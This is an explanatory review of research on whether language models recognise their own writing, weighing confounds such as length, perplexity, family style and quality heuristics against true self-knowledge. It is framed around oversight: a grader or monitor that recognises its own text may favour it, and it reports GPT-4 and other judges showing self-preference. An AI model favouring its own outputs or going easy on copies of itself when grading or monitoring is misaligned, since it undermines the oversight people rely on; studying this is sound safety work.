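# How to tell whether a language model recognises its own text or only a familiar style

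## What would count as a model recognising its own text?

In research on large language models, self-recognition means that a model correctly attributes a text to itself because the text is its own. Since 2024, researchers have reported conflicting results on whether models can do this. The question matters because developers use models to grade and monitor other models. A grader that recognises its own text might favour it, and a monitor might be too lenient towards a copy of itself.

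In a typical test, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*) asked GPT-4 to summarise a news article in one sentence of at most 30 words. In a separate prompt, they showed GPT-4 the same article with two summaries, its own and one by a human or another model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 could answer only "1" or "2", and it had no memory of the earlier prompt, so it had to judge from the texts alone. They then swapped the two summaries and asked again, because models tend to favour one position. Averaged over the study's tasks, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the order changed, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. They therefore scored the probability that the model gave each answer, averaged over both orders.

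GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. OpenAI and Meta have since replaced all three models, but the result is still hard to interpret, because a model can do well on this test without knowing anything about itself.

### Test formats and chance levels

The test above is a paired test, so random guessing would score 50% on average. A judge that always answered "1" would also score 50%, provided that every pair appears in both orders.

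An individual test shows the judge one text and asks whether the judge wrote it, yes or no. Its chance level depends on how much of the pool the judge wrote. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) told each judge that half of the pool was its own work, so guessing scores 50%. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) pooled 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, and asked each model about every text, so a judge that always answers "no" scores 90%.

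In a forced choice, the judge must select from a fixed set of options. The paired test is the smallest case, with two. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had judges find their own answer among two, three or five, where guessing would be right 50%, 33% and 20% of the time. The options can also be model names. Bai and colleagues gave their judges one text and a list of the ten models, so chance was 10%.

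Raw scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable. Davidson and colleagues put them on one scale with a simple model of the judge. The judge gives every answer a score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For other authors' answers the distribution centres on 0, for the judge's own answer it centres on X, and the judge picks the highest score. With n answers on show,

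P(correct) = ∫ φ(z − X) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. If X is 0, the judge is guessing and scores 1/n. If X is 1, it scores 76% with two answers, 63% with three and 49% with five, so one level of ability can look like three. The model also assumes that the judge has no favourites among the other authors. That is a big assumption, and a judge that finds one rival's answers better than the rest breaks it.

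The placement of the candidate texts also matters. Most experimenters paste them into the user's message. St. Amand and colleagues also tried presenting them as the judge's own earlier replies in the conversation, and median accuracy was lower.

### What else could produce a good score

Panickssery and colleagues defined self-recognition as the ability to distinguish one's own outputs from those of humans and other models. They used "self" in what they called a prosaic sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. On that definition, a high enough score counts as self-recognition. The stricter definition also requires that the model answer correctly because the text is its own. Most of the disagreement is about this requirement, since a model can reach the right answer for several other reasons.

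The simplest alternative explanation is that the judge detects machine prose. If a human wrote the other text, the judge can identify its own from the general style of chatbots, without recognising its own style.

A model that seems to recognise its own text may only recognise the style of its model family. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, which makes their writing similar. When Davidson and colleagues compared the answers of ten models numerically, models of the same family mostly gave similar answers, with Claude 3 Opus as the exception. A model that identifies any text in its family's style as its own will easily distinguish its text from that of unrelated models, but it will also mistake text from related models for its own.

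Familiar wording is a subtler candidate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is under those probabilities. A model generates text from words to which it gave a high probability, so its own text should have low perplexity when it reads it back. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related effect in five chat models, each of which was more certain about the next word when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's. But a model is also very certain about text it has memorised from the web, so a model that judged authorship by predictability would also claim famous speeches as its own.

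A model could also identify its own text from surface cues such as length, formatting, an opening "Sure, here is a summary", or a refusal to answer. Davidson and colleagues found that on the questions where judges scored best, the judge's own answers often had preambles, refusals or distinctive formatting.

Finally, the judge may follow a quality heuristic and claim whichever text seems best as its own. Davidson and colleagues found signs of this in 2024, and St. Amand and colleagues found more in newer models. A strong model that follows this heuristic will appear to recognise its own text, because it did write the better text in most pairs.

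A judge can use these cues and still recognise its own text, as long as it uses them because they are true of its own writing. All recognition relies on some cue. People know their own handwriting by its slant, for example, and we still count that as recognition. Panickssery and colleagues concede that if a model identifies itself by its verbosity, then verbosity is how it recognises itself.

### Telling two styles apart, and knowing which is one's own

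In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) reserve "true" self-recognition for knowledge of one's own writing style. They use "discriminability" for the lesser ability to notice that two sets of texts differ.

Their results include a case where a model could tell texts apart but misidentified its own. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has a base version, which learned only to continue text, and a chat version, which Meta trained further to answer users. Both wrote longer news summaries than human journalists did, and both used length as a cue. The chat model identified the longer summary as its own, which was usually correct. The base model identified the longer summary as someone else's, and did worse than when the experimenters trimmed all the texts to equal length. In general, a judge that scores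 20% on a paired test separates the texts just as well as one that scores 80%, but it usually picks the wrong text as its own.

A model can also be trained to claim another model's text. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to claim the outputs of a Qwen model from Alibaba. This kind of training carried over to test formats that the judge had not practised. When GPT-OSS then had to rank answers by quality, it moved Qwen's answers up by more than one place on average. It had learned to identify another model's style and call it its own.

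A judge that correctly decides "this is how GPT-4 writes" still needs a further belief about itself to conclude "I wrote this". The philosopher John Perry illustrates this gap in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but no description of that person, however full, explains why he stopped and looked in his own cart unless we add that he believed "I am that shopper". Perry still defends the point in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022).

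### Sensitivity and response bias

An individual test can also mislead because a judge may be too ready or too reluctant to say yes. In the 2024 experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was the only model that could separate authors in this format to any real degree, yet it denied writing almost everything, including its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards yes. Bai and colleagues found the same spread in 2025, when GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text, while GLM, a Chinese model, claimed nearly half of the pool. In one of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the ground that claiming authorship without certainty is a bad idea. An answer given for that reason is weak evidence of what GPT-5 can detect.

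Distinguishing recognition from a general tendency to claim texts takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of a judge's own texts that it claims, meaning that it labels them as its own. The false-alarm rate is the share of other authors' texts that it claims. Suppose two judges each see 100 of their own texts and 100 by others. Judge A claims 20 of its own and 5 of the others, while Judge B claims 80 of its own and 70 of the others. B finds four times as many of its own texts as A, but largely because it claims most texts, whoever wrote them.

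Psychologists measure sensitivity in such cases with d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion to standard deviations on the normal curve. Judge A scores −0.84 + 1.64 = 0.80 and judge B scores 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32, so A is clearly better at telling its texts from the rest. Response bias is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. It is 1.24 for A, a strong lean towards denial, and −0.68 for B.

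Accuracy alone hides most of this. On the balanced pool, A and B have similar scores of 57.5% and 55%. On a pool like that of Bai and colleagues, where only a tenth of the texts are the judge's own, A would score 87.5%, which is less than the 90% that a judge with no sensitivity would get by always saying no. A score below 90% in that design therefore does not show that a model cannot recognise its own text. Testing that requires looking at hits and false alarms separately.

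St. Amand and colleagues give a judge's own texts and everyone else's equal weight, so a judge that always denies authorship scores only 50%. This removes the reward for bias, but bias still lowers the score. Judge A gets 57.5%, whereas an unbiased judge of the same sensitivity would get about 66%. Ackerman and Panickssery instead count how often the model gives "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the other author's. A general reluctance to say yes lowers both probabilities and largely cancels out. A paired test also avoids a lean towards yes or no, because the judge must claim exactly one text, but the judge can still lean towards the first or second position.

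### What each explanation predicts

We can tell the rival explanations apart by testing the judge against the right opponents. Suppose it takes paired tests against a human, a weaker but long-winded model from another developer, a stronger model from another developer, a sibling (a larger and somewhat better model from the same release), and an earlier version of itself. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage correct, where chance is 50.

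| If the judge relies on... | Human | Weaker stranger | Stronger stranger | Sibling | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge of its own writing | 90 | 85 | 85 | 70 | 75 |
| machine prose | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| family style | 90 | 85 | 85 | 50 | 50 |
| familiar wording | 80 | 75 | 65 | 50 | 55 |
| length ("mine is the longer one") | 85 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| quality ("mine is the better one") | 80 | 85 | 20 | 35 | 75 |

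The human column, where judges tend to do best, is nearly useless for telling the explanations apart because they all predict a good score there. Even the quality heuristic does, since model judges often rate human news summaries below their own.

Comparison with a stronger model from another family exposes a judge that simply claims the better text as its own. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 20% means that the judge is following a rule that favours the other author's text. Comparisons with a sibling model and an earlier version expose a judge that relies on family style, because it can tell its own text from that of any model outside the family but scores only about 50% against these two.

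Some data support the pattern in the familiar-wording row. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the perplexity of various summaries of CNN stories for Llama 3 8B, meaning how poorly the model predicted their wording. Its own summary had the lower perplexity in 80% of pairs with a human's, 65% with GPT-4's and only 46% with that of Llama 2 13B, an older model from the same family. A judge that always chose the lower-perplexity summary as its own would have scored exactly those percentages. The scores in the length row depend only on who writes more, not on how strong or closely related the models are, and they all fall to 50 if the experimenter trims the texts to equal length.

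Real judges will not fit neatly into one row. Imagine a judge that uses knowledge of its own writing in half of the pairs and the quality heuristic in the other half. It scores 85% against the weaker stranger. Against the stronger stranger it scores 52.5%, the average of 85 from its knowledge and 20 from the heuristic, which looks like guessing despite that knowledge. A score near 50% can also arise because two siblings write so alike that even a judge with true self-recognition cannot separate them. It then scores the same against its sibling as a judge that knows only the family style. Ackerman and Panickssery argue along similar lines that chat models, having had similar training, should be hard to tell from each other and easy to tell from humans. They may be right, but a judge that only detects machine prose would produce the same pattern.

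### Which self?

All of this assumes that we know which texts are the judge's own, which depends on what "self" means. It could mean an exact set of weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), a version such as GPT-4.1 (regardless of who hosts it or in what form), or a family such as all GPT models. St. Amand and colleagues list this choice among the things an experiment could vary, and according to them, the earlier studies all took "self" to mean the same model.

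Whether a model's "own text" means text from the same weights or from the same model family affects both the right answer and the chance level. If a judge claims its sibling's text as its own, it is wrong about the weights but right about the family, so the 50s in the family-style row count as failures only if the weights must match. The list of ten names in Bai and colleagues' test includes GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5. If GPT-4.1 may name any of these three, guessing succeeds 30% of the time instead of 10%.

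One set of weights can also play several characters. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write and read text under the same or different personas, and the model was more certain about the next word when the personas matched. It is debatable whether a model playing a scientist should claim text it wrote as a pirate. The usual tests would count that claim as correct because they define the author as the model, whatever role it was playing.

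Even the strictest reading, in which "self" means an exact set of weights, is harder to apply than it looks. St. Amand and colleagues warn that some of the models they tested have since moved to other hosts, where the same name may refer to a different copy. Fine-tuning a judge also causes a problem, because it changes the weights. Panickssery and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90% accuracy by fine-tuning them on 500 examples, but the summaries these judges learned to identify as their own came from the models as they were before fine-tuning. On the strictest reading, neither summary in any of those questions was the judge's own.

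## Can length, formatting or familiar wording explain success?

The best-known positive results date from 2024. They still matter because later experimenters adopted the tests, and one follow-up study checked in detail whether a model could pass them using shallow cues.

### The summarisation tests

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 BBC stories and 1,000 stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a summary by a journalist. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise every story, in one sentence for the BBC stories and in three or four short lines for the others. They then tested each model on pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by the journalist or one of the other two models.

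The paper reports that all three judges scored above 50%, but its detailed results firmly support this only for GPT-4. In the table below, the mean score is the average probability the judge gave to the right answer. The other columns count the judge's choices when it saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge and stories | Mean score | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changed with the order |
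|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BBC | 0.672 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.747 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, BBC | 0.535 | 27% | 15% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.481 | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| Llama 2, BBC | 0.514 | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.505 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On the CNN stories, Llama 2 chose by position in almost every pair, so its score of 0.505 reflects slight shifts in probability that never changed an answer. GPT-3.5 was wrong more often than right on the same stories. In the pairs where the order did not change its answer, GPT-4 was right 78% of the time on BBC stories and 96% of the time on CNN stories.

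All three judges were best at distinguishing their own summaries from the journalists'. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its own from GPT-4's. The experimenters also showed GPT-4 one summary at a time and measured its confidence that it had written each one. On BBC stories, its own summary received 71% of the combined confidence when compared with a journalist's, 64% with Llama 2's, 56% with that of Anthropic's Claude 2 and 53% with GPT-3.5's, where 50% would mean no difference. A judge that recognises its own style could produce this ordering, but so could one that recognises only the general style of OpenAI's chatbots.

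The result also depended on the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), *TuringMirror*, in which the judges compared ten-sentence fables. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

Formatting probably explains little of GPT-4's success with the summaries. The experimenters deleted openings such as "Here are some highlights", removed bullet points and gave all the summaries the same punctuation and initial capitals. But they could not remove the difference in genre. One journalist's line is written like a headline: "Harry Potter star Daniel Radcliffe gets £20M fortune as he turns 18 Monday". A model that can identify news style can attribute that line to a journalist even if it cannot predict how it would have summarised the story itself.

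### What fine-tuning taught the judges

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs from 500 stories, with the correct answer supplied each time. After training on CNN stories, GPT-3.5's mean score rose from 0.48 to 0.96 on new CNN stories and from 0.54 to 0.76 on BBC stories. After training on BBC stories, it scored 0.90 on BBC stories and 0.74 on CNN stories. Since its scores also rose on the site it wasn't trained on, GPT-3.5 learned more than the quirks of one news site.

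The paper also claims an accuracy above 90% for Llama 2, but in its table of mean scores no version of Llama 2 with this training scores above 0.80. The Llama figures warrant caution in any case, because the same table gives 0.949 on CNN stories to a Llama 2 that had learned to answer "1" every time, which must result in a score of 0.5.

Panickssery and colleagues were mainly interested in self-preference, so they also asked the judges which summary they preferred. Across the many fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose with self-recognition, roughly along a straight line. The researchers take this as initial evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it. As a control, they trained other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these copies fell on the same line.

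One of the control copies shows how easily length can influence answers about authorship. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, it scored only 0.169 when asked which summary it had written, and 0.188 on preferring its own. It had apparently kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. This led it to the wrong text because GPT-3.5 writes short CNN summaries (the shortest of any author in a later comparison by Ackerman and Panickssery). The copy's scores closely fit the linear relationship between recognition and preference, but most likely because both answers came from one cue. The linear relationship is therefore weak evidence that recognition causes preference.

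### Continuing a text instead of summarising it

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) includes a harder test. The paper introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In this test, a model was shown the beginning of a human-written text, taken from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act, and asked to write a plausible continuation. Later it had to tell its own continuation from the real one. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, several larger models succeeded, while the small Llama 2 chat model did not. Laine and colleagues were mainly interested in which prompts brought the ability out, so their results don't show what the successful models relied on.

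The task should partly hide a chatbot's usual style, because a model that continues a Reddit post has to write like a Reddit user. It does not hide that style completely. The person who wrote the real continuation knew where the text was going, but the model has to guess, so its version may be blander and more predictable.

### Texts of equal length

Ackerman and Panickssery investigated which cues a successful judge uses. Their judge was the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and they tested it on four kinds of text: summaries of CNN stories, summaries of BBC stories, summaries of Wikipedia articles or facts extracted from them (the Dolly dataset), and continuations from SAD. They used longer SAD excerpts than Laine and colleagues had, to give the judge more text to work from.

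In the first round of paired tests, Llama 3 could distinguish its own text from a human's on all four datasets, and from other models' text on every dataset except SAD. These results looked suspiciously good, so the experimenters checked the lengths of the texts. Llama 3's summary was longer than the journalist's in 98% of the CNN pairs and 96% of the BBC pairs, and the longer its text was relative to the alternative, the more likely it was to pick it as its own.

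They therefore trimmed every text to the same number of characters. If they had trimmed only some, a sentence that broke off in the middle would have revealed its author. As a check, they also used only texts that already matched in length, and got similar results.

When the texts were equal in length, Llama 3 lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its text from a human's, though mostly less well than before. It improved at this on the Wikipedia texts, where the humans had usually written more than Llama 3, so its tendency to claim the longer text had lowered its score.

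Llama 3's success against other models vanished partly because it had depended more on length than its success against journalists had. On CNN stories, the correlation between relative length and Llama 3's choice was 0.10 against journalists, 0.15 against GPT-3.5, 0.16 against Claude 2 and 0.25 against the larger of two Llama 2 models. On BBC stories, it was 0.21 against journalists and between 0.22 and 0.31 against the five chat models. These correlations are all weak, so length explained only part of Llama 3's choices, but without it Llama 3 had little else to distinguish one chat model from another.

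Llama 3 had other cues for telling its own text from human text. It may have known a style that it shares with other chatbots, as Ackerman and Panickssery think, or it may only have been able to tell machine prose from human prose. Another result points to the second, simpler explanation. After the trimming, the only other model whose text Llama 3 could still tell from its own was its base version, whose output was sometimes garbled. So Llama 3 still succeeded only against humans and its base version, the two sources that sound least like a chat assistant.

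Trimming also deletes the end of every long text, along with any real evidence of style it contained. Some of the loss against other models may therefore come from having less text to read.

### One text at a time

A paired test lets a judge compare two texts and guess what the difference means, so Ackerman and Panickssery also ran individual tests on both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. They measured accuracy as how often "Yes" was more probable after the judge's own text, so chance is 50%. The first two columns describe the chat model's texts, with length measured before trimming.

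| Texts | Own text longer than the human's | Own text more predictable to the judge | Accuracy, chat model | Accuracy, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 98% | 80% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 96% | 54% | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia (Dolly) | 32% | 64% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations (SAD) | 83% | 99% | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on three of the four datasets. Its 52.3% on the Wikipedia texts could easily be luck, and so could all four of the base model's scores. Even the best result, 65.8% on this measure, is modest. If the judge's confidence follows normal curves, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.58, and an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would label about 61% of single texts correctly. Larger models may do better. Ackerman and Panickssery ran the same test on the Wikipedia texts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model of the time,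 and report that it clearly outperformed Llama 3 8B.

In these tests the judge also saw the source article or opening and the instructions to the writer. When the experimenters removed this context, its accuracy on SAD hardly changed, at 65.6%. On a new set of answers to questions from Quora, also without context, it was 62.3%. These texts are about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Llama 3 could evidently judge them by their wording alone. The news summaries are much shorter, and accuracy on them fell to 53.2% for CNN stories and to a significantly worse-than-chance 40.6% for BBC stories.

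Llama 3 therefore did not recognise a 25-word BBC summary by how it sounded. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that it used the context to correct a misleading first impression, for example by considering which facts it would have picked from the article. If so, the model has an interesting kind of self-knowledge, about what it would write as well as how. But the context also contained the instructions, and a judge could simply check how well the summary followed them. That check could tell the summaries apart because Llama 3 had written to those instructions, while the journalist had followed newsroom habits.

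### Familiar wording

A judge might also claim whatever text has a low perplexity for it. For a text x of t tokens, the formula for perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ],

where p is the probability that the judge gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose that a text has four tokens and that the judge gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.04, or about 2.2. The judge was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely words. If the probabilities had been 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.04, the perplexity would have been about 7.1.

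Machine text tends to have a lower perplexity than human writing, which is why many detectors of machine text use the measure, as *A Perplexity and Menger Curvature-Based Approach for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) explains. A judge that claimed the less perplexing text would therefore do well against most humans. It would do badly against its relatives, and a little information theory shows why. If the judge writes by sampling from its own probabilities P, the logarithm of its perplexity on its own text averages out at the entropy of P, a measure of how varied its writing is. On the text of another author, who writes with probabilities Q, the average is

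H(Q) + D(Q‖P),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the other author's writing and D(Q‖P) measures how far that author's habits depart from what the judge expects. Both terms matter. An unrelated chatbot may write with the same variety as the judge but have different habits. With invented figures of 0.80 for the entropy of each and 0.30 for the difference, the judge has a perplexity of 2.2 on its own text and 3.0 on the stranger's. A sibling has nearly the same habits, so its D might be only 0.05. If it also writes a little more monotonously, with an entropy of 0.70, the judge's perplexity on the sibling's text is 2.1. The judge finds its sibling more familiar than itself, and would claim the wrong text.

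Ackerman and Panickssery found that on CNN stories, Llama 3's perplexity was about half as high on its own summaries as on those by journalists and Claude 2. But it was typically 1.1 times as high on its own summaries as on those by Llama 2 13B, an older model from the same family. On BBC stories, that ratio was 0.94. Low perplexity is therefore a decent sign that a text comes from a similar kind of chatbot, but it doesn't reliably show which one wrote it.

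Llama 3 does not seem to have used the predictability of the wording to recognise its own text. If it had, it would have claimed its own text most often when that text was much more predictable than the rival one, and the correlation between relative perplexity and its choices would have been clearly negative. The correlations ran from −0.04 to 0.16 and most were positive, so Llama 3 was if anything slightly more likely to claim its own text when the wording was less predictable to it. On SAD, its own continuation had lower perplexity than the human's in 99% of the pairs. That leaves too little variation for a correlation to be very informative, but a judge that always picked the more predictable text would have been almost perfect there. In most of the comparisons, Llama 3 did worse than that rule would have done.

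### Does low perplexity explain self-preference?

Other evidence from the same year seems to point the opposite way. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argue in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models favour their own answers only because they favour any text with a low perplexity. They had eight chat models pick the better answer in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

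To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human raters chose each answer. Four of the six judges they could examine favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges favoured an answer about as often whether or not they had written it. If recognition also affected their choices, their own answers should have had an extra advantage.

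This is a good control, but it leaves out GPT-4, the judge with by far the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Of the six remaining judges, all small open models, only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B had a substantial self-preference to explain. Wataoka and colleagues added several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, and these also favoured lower-perplexity answers more than people did. But the dataset contained no human-rated answers by these Llama models, so they rated only other models' answers. The follow-up therefore shows that stronger models favour familiar text, but it does not test how they judge their own.

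*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested the perplexity explanation on nine newer open models, measuring self-preference as a ratio where 1 means none. If perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to 1 among texts that are all very familiar to the judge. In the most familiar quarter of the texts, it was 1.03 for answers to medical questions, close to the predicted value, but 1.48 for computer code. The study also asked the judges whether they had written each text. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they correctly claimed, and lower for those they denied writing. We would expect this difference if recognition contributed to self-preference, but also if a judge both prefers and claims the code that looks best to it.

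An experiment by Panickssery and colleagues comes closer to separating familiarity from beliefs about authorship. They labelled each summary with an author's name, using either the correct names or swapped ones, and left the text unchanged, so the summaries were as familiar to the judge as before. On BBC stories, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with the correct labels to 0.32 with the swapped ones. On CNN stories it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels had no effect on Llama 2. Beliefs about authorship can therefore change a judge's ratings, at least sometimes, although the name "GPT-4" may also have served as a sign of quality.

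The findings about Llama 3 and those of Wataoka and colleagues do not strictly conflict, because "which answer is better?" and "which answer did you write?" are different questions. A person may enjoy a familiar phrase without thinking that they coined it. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that models have two separate mechanisms, one that makes them respond differently to their own text and another that they use when asked about it. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B could report whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. The researchers could reverse this report without altering the internal activity that tracks surprise, and altering that activity alone did not change the report. This supports the proposal, but judging two pasted summaries is a different task, and the second mechanism may not be the same there.

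### What does the base model's failure show?

After ruling out length and perplexity, Ackerman and Panickssery base their argument for real self-knowledge largely on a comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Both versions were trained on the same web text, so they should be equally good at recognising human writing. If spotting unfamiliar or inhuman prose were enough to pass the test, both should pass, but only the chat version does. They conclude that the chat version most likely gained experience of its own output during later training and uses it to recognise its writing.

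The comparison counts against the simplest version of the machine-prose explanation, but the base model may have failed for other reasons. Nobody trained it to answer questions with "Yes" or "No". Its scores of 48.5% to 50.3% are what we would expect from a model that cannot recognise its own writing or from one that cannot do the test. It did respond to length in the paired tests, so it had some ability to do the task, though perhaps not enough to use a faint cue in a single text.

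A deeper problem is that the word "you" has a clearer meaning for a chat model than for a base model. In "did you write this?", a chat model is trained to treat "you" as fairly definitely the assistant that produces the replies. For a base model, the question is a line in a document, and the most likely next line depends on who might be speaking there. A base model could distinguish the style of its own output perfectly well without connecting it to the word "I". Ackerman and Panickssery found a hint of this. Even in the base model, an internal signal was on average stronger for text the model had written itself, but the signal had no bearing on its answers.

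A model also probably doesn't need to have been trained on its own output to respond to it differently. The chat models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested were more certain about the next word when reading their own text, but the base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. This agrees with Ackerman and Panickssery. Asvin G. and Lindsey also followed an open model, OLMo-3 32B, through the stages of its training. The difference first appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers, and at that stage only for text in the assistant's place in the conversation. It spread to text in other places when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Neither stage trained the model on its own current output. Training a model to write in a certain style as "the assistant" may be enough to produce the difference.

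Two experiments would help to separate these possibilities. The first is to train a base model to answer yes-or-no questions unrelated to authorship and then repeat the self-recognition test. If the model still fails, the reason is not that it can't answer yes-or-no questions. The second is to turn a base model into an assistant by training it only on another chatbot's answers, and then test whose text it identifies as its own. If it picks the other chatbot's text, it has learned what "the assistant" sounds like rather than what its own writing sounds like.

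Ackerman and Panickssery reconsidered their control for length after the base model wrongly classified the longer summary as not its own. Since only the chat model used length correctly, they suggest that its use of length may have been true self-knowledge rather than a confound, and that they removed it by trimming the texts. If so, the results with equal lengths underestimate the chat model's ability to recognise its own text.

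The Wikipedia texts count against this, though it is partly right. Llama 3's text was longer than the human's in only 32% of those pairs, but the model was still more likely to claim its own text when that text was relatively long. The correlation was 0.41, about twice as strong as on the BBC summaries and four times as strong as on the CNN ones. Detailed knowledge of its own habits would have included the fact that it keeps such answers short. Llama 3 seems to have relied only on a general association between length and its own writing. That association was accurate enough for its news summaries, but it could not have distinguished them from other models' summaries, since GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 wrote CNN summaries of about the same length.

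## What happens when the text is paraphrased?

Trimming texts to equal length removes one cue but leaves the wording unchanged, while paraphrasing changes the wording and keeps most of the meaning. A judge that still identifies its own text after someone paraphrases it must be relying on something other than the wording, such as the facts it chose or the conclusion it reached. If it can no longer identify the text, it probably relied on the wording.

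### Crossing content with wording

The cleanest version of this control uses four kinds of text. The judge and a rival model answer the same question, and then each rewords both answers, so a text's content and wording can come from the same model or from different ones. The experimenter shows the judge one text at a time and records how many it labels as its own. The percentages below are invented.

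| Content from | Wording from | Claimed by a judge that detects style | Claimed by a judge that recognises content | Claimed by a judge that does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge | judge | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| judge | rival | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| rival | judge | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| rival | rival | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An ordinary test of self-recognition uses only the top and bottom rows, so it can't distinguish the style detector from the content recogniser, whose scores differ only on the mixed texts.

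For the judge that does both, we can measure the effect of wording by comparing texts with the same content. The judge's own wording raises the claim rate from 50% to 75% when the content is its own, and from 20% to 45% when the content is the rival's, an increase of 25 percentage points in each case. Comparing texts with the same wording gives an effect of 30 points for content. A judge that claims more texts in general would have higher rates in every row but similar differences between them.

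The two effects may not simply add together. A judge might claim 75% of the texts that match its own writing in both style and content, but only 20% to 25% of all the others. That would be a more interesting result, because neither familiar style nor familiar content would be enough on its own to make the judge claim a text.

Paired tests can use the same texts. If both answers are in the judge's wording, a style detector scores about 50%, while a judge that recognises its own content does as well as before. If an answer with the judge's content in the rival's wording is paired with one that has the rival's content in the judge's wording, the style detector picks the one with the rival's content.

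A large effect of content would not prove recognition. The judge may label an answer as its own just because it agrees with the answer, and other models may agree with it too.

### What rewriting leaves behind, and what it adds

Experimenters have used three kinds of rewriting, which test different things. Replacing a few words with synonyms leaves the sentence structure, the length and most of the vocabulary unchanged. If the judge's score drops, the judge was sensitive to those words, but if the score holds up we learn little, since most of the style is still there. Another method is to have a third model rewrite the text from start to finish. If it rewrites both the judge's answer and the other model's, they both end up in the third model's style. If it rewrites only the judge's answer, the change in style adds a new difference between the two. Finally, the judge can reword the other model's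 answer, so that both answers have the judge's wording.

Even a thorough paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and the structure of the argument. Classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) could still identify which model had written a text after another model had paraphrased it or translated it into Chinese.

Rewriting can also add features that affect whether a model classifies a text as its own. In an early study, *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models*, Caiado and Hahsler (2023) had the September 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude each write 50 short essays and then rewrite them. In a fresh conversation, they asked each model whether a text matched its writing pattern and choice of words, using 50 BBC texts for comparison. ChatGPT classified 90% of its original essays as its own, but only 40% of its rewrites. For Claude,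 the figure rose from 4% of originals to 80% of rewrites. Bard's figure hardly changed.

The same model supplied the content and wording of both versions, so authorship can't explain such large shifts. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, flagged 12% of the originals and 8% of Claude's rewrites, so by that measure the rewrites did not look more machine-made. Something about rewriting changed the answers, but Caiado and Hahsler don't know what. In the design above, the judge and the rival should therefore each reword their own answers as well as the other's. Otherwise the experimenter would be comparing original texts with rewritten ones, and could mistake the effect of rewriting for an effect of authorship.

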